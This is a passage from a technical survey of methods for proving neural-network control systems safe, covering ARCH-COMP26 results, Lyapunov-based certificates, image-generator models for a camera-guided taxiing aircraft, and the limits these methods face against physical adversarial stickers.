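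Earlier closed-loop proofs for these networks had covered only small sets of starting states. An earlier method had taken 227 processor-hours on a related but simpler system with both speeds fixed. With the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. The proof does not apply to the original networks, but engineers could build the rounding into the aircraft's software, usually with a small loss in performance, so that the proof covers the system they fly.

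## Cameras in the loop and the reach of current tools, 2020–2026

Bak and Tran settled the question of ACAS Xu collisions by rounding a handful of inputs to a grid. Tools meant for any controller and any equations of motion cannot rely on such rounding. Their developers compare them in a yearly competition at a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the eighth round in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. They still cite the adversarial images of Szegedy and colleagues as a reason to worry about neural networks in critical systems, although none of the competition's controllers receives an image.

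### Four tools, twelve problems

The 2026 round had four tools and 12 benchmark problems. The organisers ran every tool on the same hardware and did not rank them. CORA and JuliaReach came from control engineering and bound network outputs with zonotopes or a related, more flexible kind of set. CROWN-Reach extends the image-robustness verifier α,β-CROWN to control by inserting CROWN's bounds on the control command into a Taylor model of the motion. The fourth tool, immrax, solved a different version of the problems.

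The table shows how long the other three took to prove some of the properties.

| Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, standard controller | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | Not proved |
| The same, controller trained for robustness | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum stays within limits | Not proved | 67.3 s | 824.7 s |
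| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | Not proved | No result | Not proved |
| Cart balances a pole (CartPole) | 227.2 s, smaller starting set | Not proved | No result |

(CROWN-Reach's CartPole entry appears under the name "Balancing", which seems to be the same problem.)

No tool was best on every problem. CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor but could not prove the double-pendulum property, which CROWN-Reach proved in about a minute.

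The two robot controllers have the same layers and differ only in their training. The standard controller learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues describe the robust controller's training as adversarial, but the training program updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single worst cases, which makes it closer to certified training. CORA proved the robust controller's property about 180 times as fast as the standard one's. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one.

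The docking problem remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues blame its speed limit, which rises with distance from the target and is the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The spacecraft can also start very close to that limit. At the nearest corner of the starting set and the highest starting speed, it moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so even a small error puts the computed set over the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when the starting velocities were halved. CORA had a more basic problem, because its computed set grew uncontrollably even though simulated flights stayed stable.

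CartPole is hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the requirement covers ten seconds, so error accumulates over 500 steps. CORA verified it only after each side of the starting set was reduced to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

Whether a controller meets its requirements can also depend on how often it updates its command. The tool immrax assumes that the network updates its command continuously instead of holding it fixed between updates. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller that the other three tools had proved correct reached its target range too late, and a simulation confirmed this.

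In one problem about aircraft collision avoidance, the proofs covered less than the stated property. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot each second whether to climb or descend, and the property should hold for every acceleration the pilot chooses. The tools checked only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the worst. They proved the aircraft safe for two of four initial descent rates with the middle acceleration, while CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe for only one with the worst.

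These controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, while the VGG16 classifier in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach completed its double-pendulum proof in 14 minutes, down from 40.

### Proofs for all time

Every proof in the table covers a limited period, between 1 and 10 seconds. Control engineers have a much older method for proving that a system settles at a goal and stays there, which Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number, somewhat like a store of energy that keeps draining away. It is zero at the goal $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ at each step:

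$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

In the earlier example of a controller that halves a single number at each step, $V = x^2$ works because it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. A verifier only has to check one step from every state, so no error builds up over time. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) gives this as an advantage of the approach.

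The check is hard to pass near the goal, where $V$ can't fall much further. With Fast-Lin's straight-line bounds, a verifier can show only that the next state in the example lies within 0.35 of $0.5x$. From $x = 0.9$, the next state is between 0.1 and 0.8, so $V$ must fall. From $x = 0.2$, the range is −0.25 to 0.45, so the check fails even though the true next state is 0.1. Splitting the range of $x$ at zero fixes the sign of each ReLU's input and makes the bound exact.

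Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, adapted α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the goal for this reason. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then looked for a large set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. They chose a box $B$ around the goal and a level $\rho$, and had the verifier check that every state $x_t$ in $B$ satisfies

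$$V(x_t) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \Big(V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_t) \ \text{ and } \ x_{t+1} \in B\Big)$$

A state in the box with $V$ below $\rho$ therefore moves to another such state with a lower $V$, and this repeats forever. The method makes no guarantee about states with $V$ of at least $\rho$, so nothing has to be proved about them. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout the box and then certified only the largest level set that fitted inside it. In a simple two-dimensional example from Yang and colleagues, the older approach certifies a circle and the new one certifies the whole square around it, which is 27% larger.

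The training method is borrowed from the training of image classifiers. PGD searches the box for states that violate the condition, and the training program adjusts both functions to correct the violations. Earlier researchers had used slow exact solvers for this search. Yang and colleagues needed an exact check only at the end, when they used α,β-CROWN to verify the result. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, PGD kept finding violations of the older condition during training, so that version could not be verified.

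The final checks took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for the drone when each controller knew its exact state. When the drone had to estimate its state from six lidar distances, the check took 8.9 hours. That problem had eight dimensions. Yang and colleagues left images to future work. They also found that the published verification code for an earlier method had skipped part of the region for a six-dimensional aircraft model, and that the proof failed once the code was corrected.

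VNN-COMP now includes related problems. One, described by Ladner and colleagues, requires proving that the Lyapunov condition holds for the planar drone in randomly chosen rings around the goal. To avoid trigonometric functions, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof therefore applies to the approximate drone, and is informative about the real one only if the approximation error is small enough. Another benchmark, cersyve, tests learned certificates for systems with two to six inputs.

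### A network in place of the camera

A control system that uses a camera is harder to model. An aircraft's motion follows known equations, but no formula gives the image its camera will record at a given position, so a verifier cannot determine which images could occur in a given set of states. A small norm ball around one photograph does not solve this, because it may not include the images produced by even a slight movement of the camera.

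Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce the images. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway using a camera on the wing. The state consists of the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. At speed $v$, with a distance $L$ between the front and back wheels and a steering angle $\phi$, each step of length $\Delta t$ changes the state as follows:

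$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

The image generator came from a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN. In a cGAN, one network produces images for given conditions while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the two are trained against each other. The generator received $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables, which are extra numbers representing differences the state doesn't capture, such as whether a centreline dash was in view. It learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels.

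Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering command, which existing tools can analyse. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each. They then worked out from those bounds which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions with a small heading error. If it starts on the runway within 10° of the right heading, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

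The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others. The researchers narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. To measure what the generator missed, they computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. Most training images had a close match, and even the worst match differed mainly by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge.

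That is good evidence about appearance but weak evidence about steering, because nearly identical images can produce very different commands. The study that introduced this controller had already found noise sequences that could steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz and colleagues proposed, as future work, combining the generator with small pixel changes, which would address this gap directly.

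VNN-COMP has adopted the idea of including an image generator in the network to be verified. In its cGAN benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four latent variables and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must prove that the two distances roughly agree. The largest of these networks has 68 million parameters, but each verification problem covers a single image, not a moving vehicle.

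### When faster control is harder to prove

The taxiing controller in the 2021 proof acted only once a second. A faster controller should steer better, but in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found it harder to verify. They could prove 90% of states safe at one command per second, 76% at ten, and 0% at a hundred.

Much of this comes from the cells, which are each about 17 centimetres wide. An aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline moves less than a centimetre sideways in a hundredth of a second, but that is enough for some states in the cell to cross into the next one. The program must then treat the whole next cell as reachable, and the same thing happens a hundredth of a second later.

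They replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus a margin for error, and used CORA to follow the continuous motion. This raised the provable share to 84%, if the margins were large enough. They used α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, to check the margins, but for about 80% of the cells the tools ran out of time or crashed, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours per query. The 84% figure is therefore not fully proven. The unresolved queries became another VNN-COMP benchmark, LinearizeNN.

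### One image for each state

Latent variables make a generator's images more varied, but a verifier must allow for every value they could take, which adds uncertainty at every step of the loop. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) left them out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so their generator makes exactly one 96 × 96 image for each state. Its training gives most weight to the pixels that affect the controller and penalises differences between the commands produced from real and generated images.

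The tests compared the new generator with a cGAN on a simulated braking car and three standard control problems, including CartPole. The verifier computes a range for the margin by which the system meets or misses its requirement. Without latent variables, this range was between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. In simulation, trajectories with the new generator differed from those with the real camera by less than 1% of each variable's range on the three standard problems, and by 4.45% on the braking car. The cGAN's trajectories differed more on all four.

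Geng and colleagues consider latent variables harmful because they have no physical meaning and produce images that the camera never would. This criticism is fair for the cGANs they tested, but a real camera can also produce different images of the same state, because shadows, rain and worn paint change the picture even when the car stays in place. Some of the extra precision comes from ignoring this variation.

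The proofs also cover only 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds for CartPole, while the ARCH-COMP version lasts ten seconds. Even over this short span, the method left 8% of CartPole's starting set undecided after 800 seconds of computing. Geng and colleagues found that most of the remaining looseness came from the vision networks, not from the equations of motion.

### Bounding the error instead of the image

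Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid modelling images altogether. They assume that the vision system's estimate of the state is wrong by some error $e$ within known limits, and let an imaginary opponent choose the worst error at every moment. If $l(x)$ is the distance to the edge of the runway, positive while the aircraft is on it, the worst-case margin over a period $T$ is

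$$V(x) = \min_{e(\cdot)} \ \min_{0 \le t \le T} \ l\big(x(t)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a safety margin, not a Lyapunov function. If $V$ is positive, no permitted sequence of errors can push the aircraft off the runway. The program computes $V$ on a grid of states by solving a differential equation backwards from the end of the period.

For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues based their error limits on the vision network's mistakes on simulator images. With limits covering 99.68% of those mistakes, they calculated that an aircraft starting on the centreline would stay on the runway for 20 seconds. The calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics card. When the limits were widened to cover 99.7%, the original steering rule failed, but they used the same calculation to find other settings that remained safe.

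They also tested a simulated lunar rover whose position error grows while its headlights are off. Trying 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state missed many states from which a collision was possible. In a simpler version, the unsafe region computed by the older tool NNV was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, because NNV's set descriptions lost precision at every step. The grid works only for a few variables, since 100 points per variable means a million points for three variables and $10^{24}$ for the 12 variables of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor.

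The guarantee also depends on errors staying within the limits used in the proof. About one in 300 ordinary test images produced an error outside those limits, and nothing prevents an adversarial image from causing a much larger one. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues write that no established method describes all the images a system might encounter in the real world. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists an unpredictable physical environment among the main obstacles to verification.

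### A sticker on a sign, seen from a moving car

The 2018 stickers kept YOLO from detecting a stop sign in most frames of a video filmed while approaching the sign. A proof that no such attack could work on a particular car would have to cover every pattern that fits on the stickers, from every distance and angle along the approach and in any light. It would also have to follow the effects through tracking and braking until the car stops.

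Some VNN-COMP benchmarks come close to single parts of this problem. One tests whether a road-sign classifier keeps its label when every pixel may change slightly, but a black and white sticker changes pixels by far more, and each test covers only one cropped picture. Another uses a small version of YOLO that predicts 845 boxes for a 52 × 52-pixel image. The verifier must prove that at least one box still finds the object, which is what the sticker attack prevents. This proof also covers only limited changes to a single image. The benchmark with a moving camera lets the camera move only as far as a car at 20 mph travels in about a microsecond.

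The methods for complete control loops do not account for the sticker, because a generator trained on unaltered scenes is unlikely to produce one. Researchers could make the sticker's colours extra inputs, but even a patch of 10 × 10 colour pixels has 300 values, compared with the two latent variables in the taxiing proof. Dividing the range of each input into smaller pieces, as that proof did, would then create far too many combinations to check.

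Lin's approach is more promising in one respect, because the cause of an error doesn't matter as long as the error stays within the limits. But someone would first have to prove how far any sticker of a given size could shift the vision system's estimate. Missing a sign is also a different kind of error from getting a position slightly wrong. The limits could be wide enough to include a missed sign, but the car would then have to be safe without seeing it.
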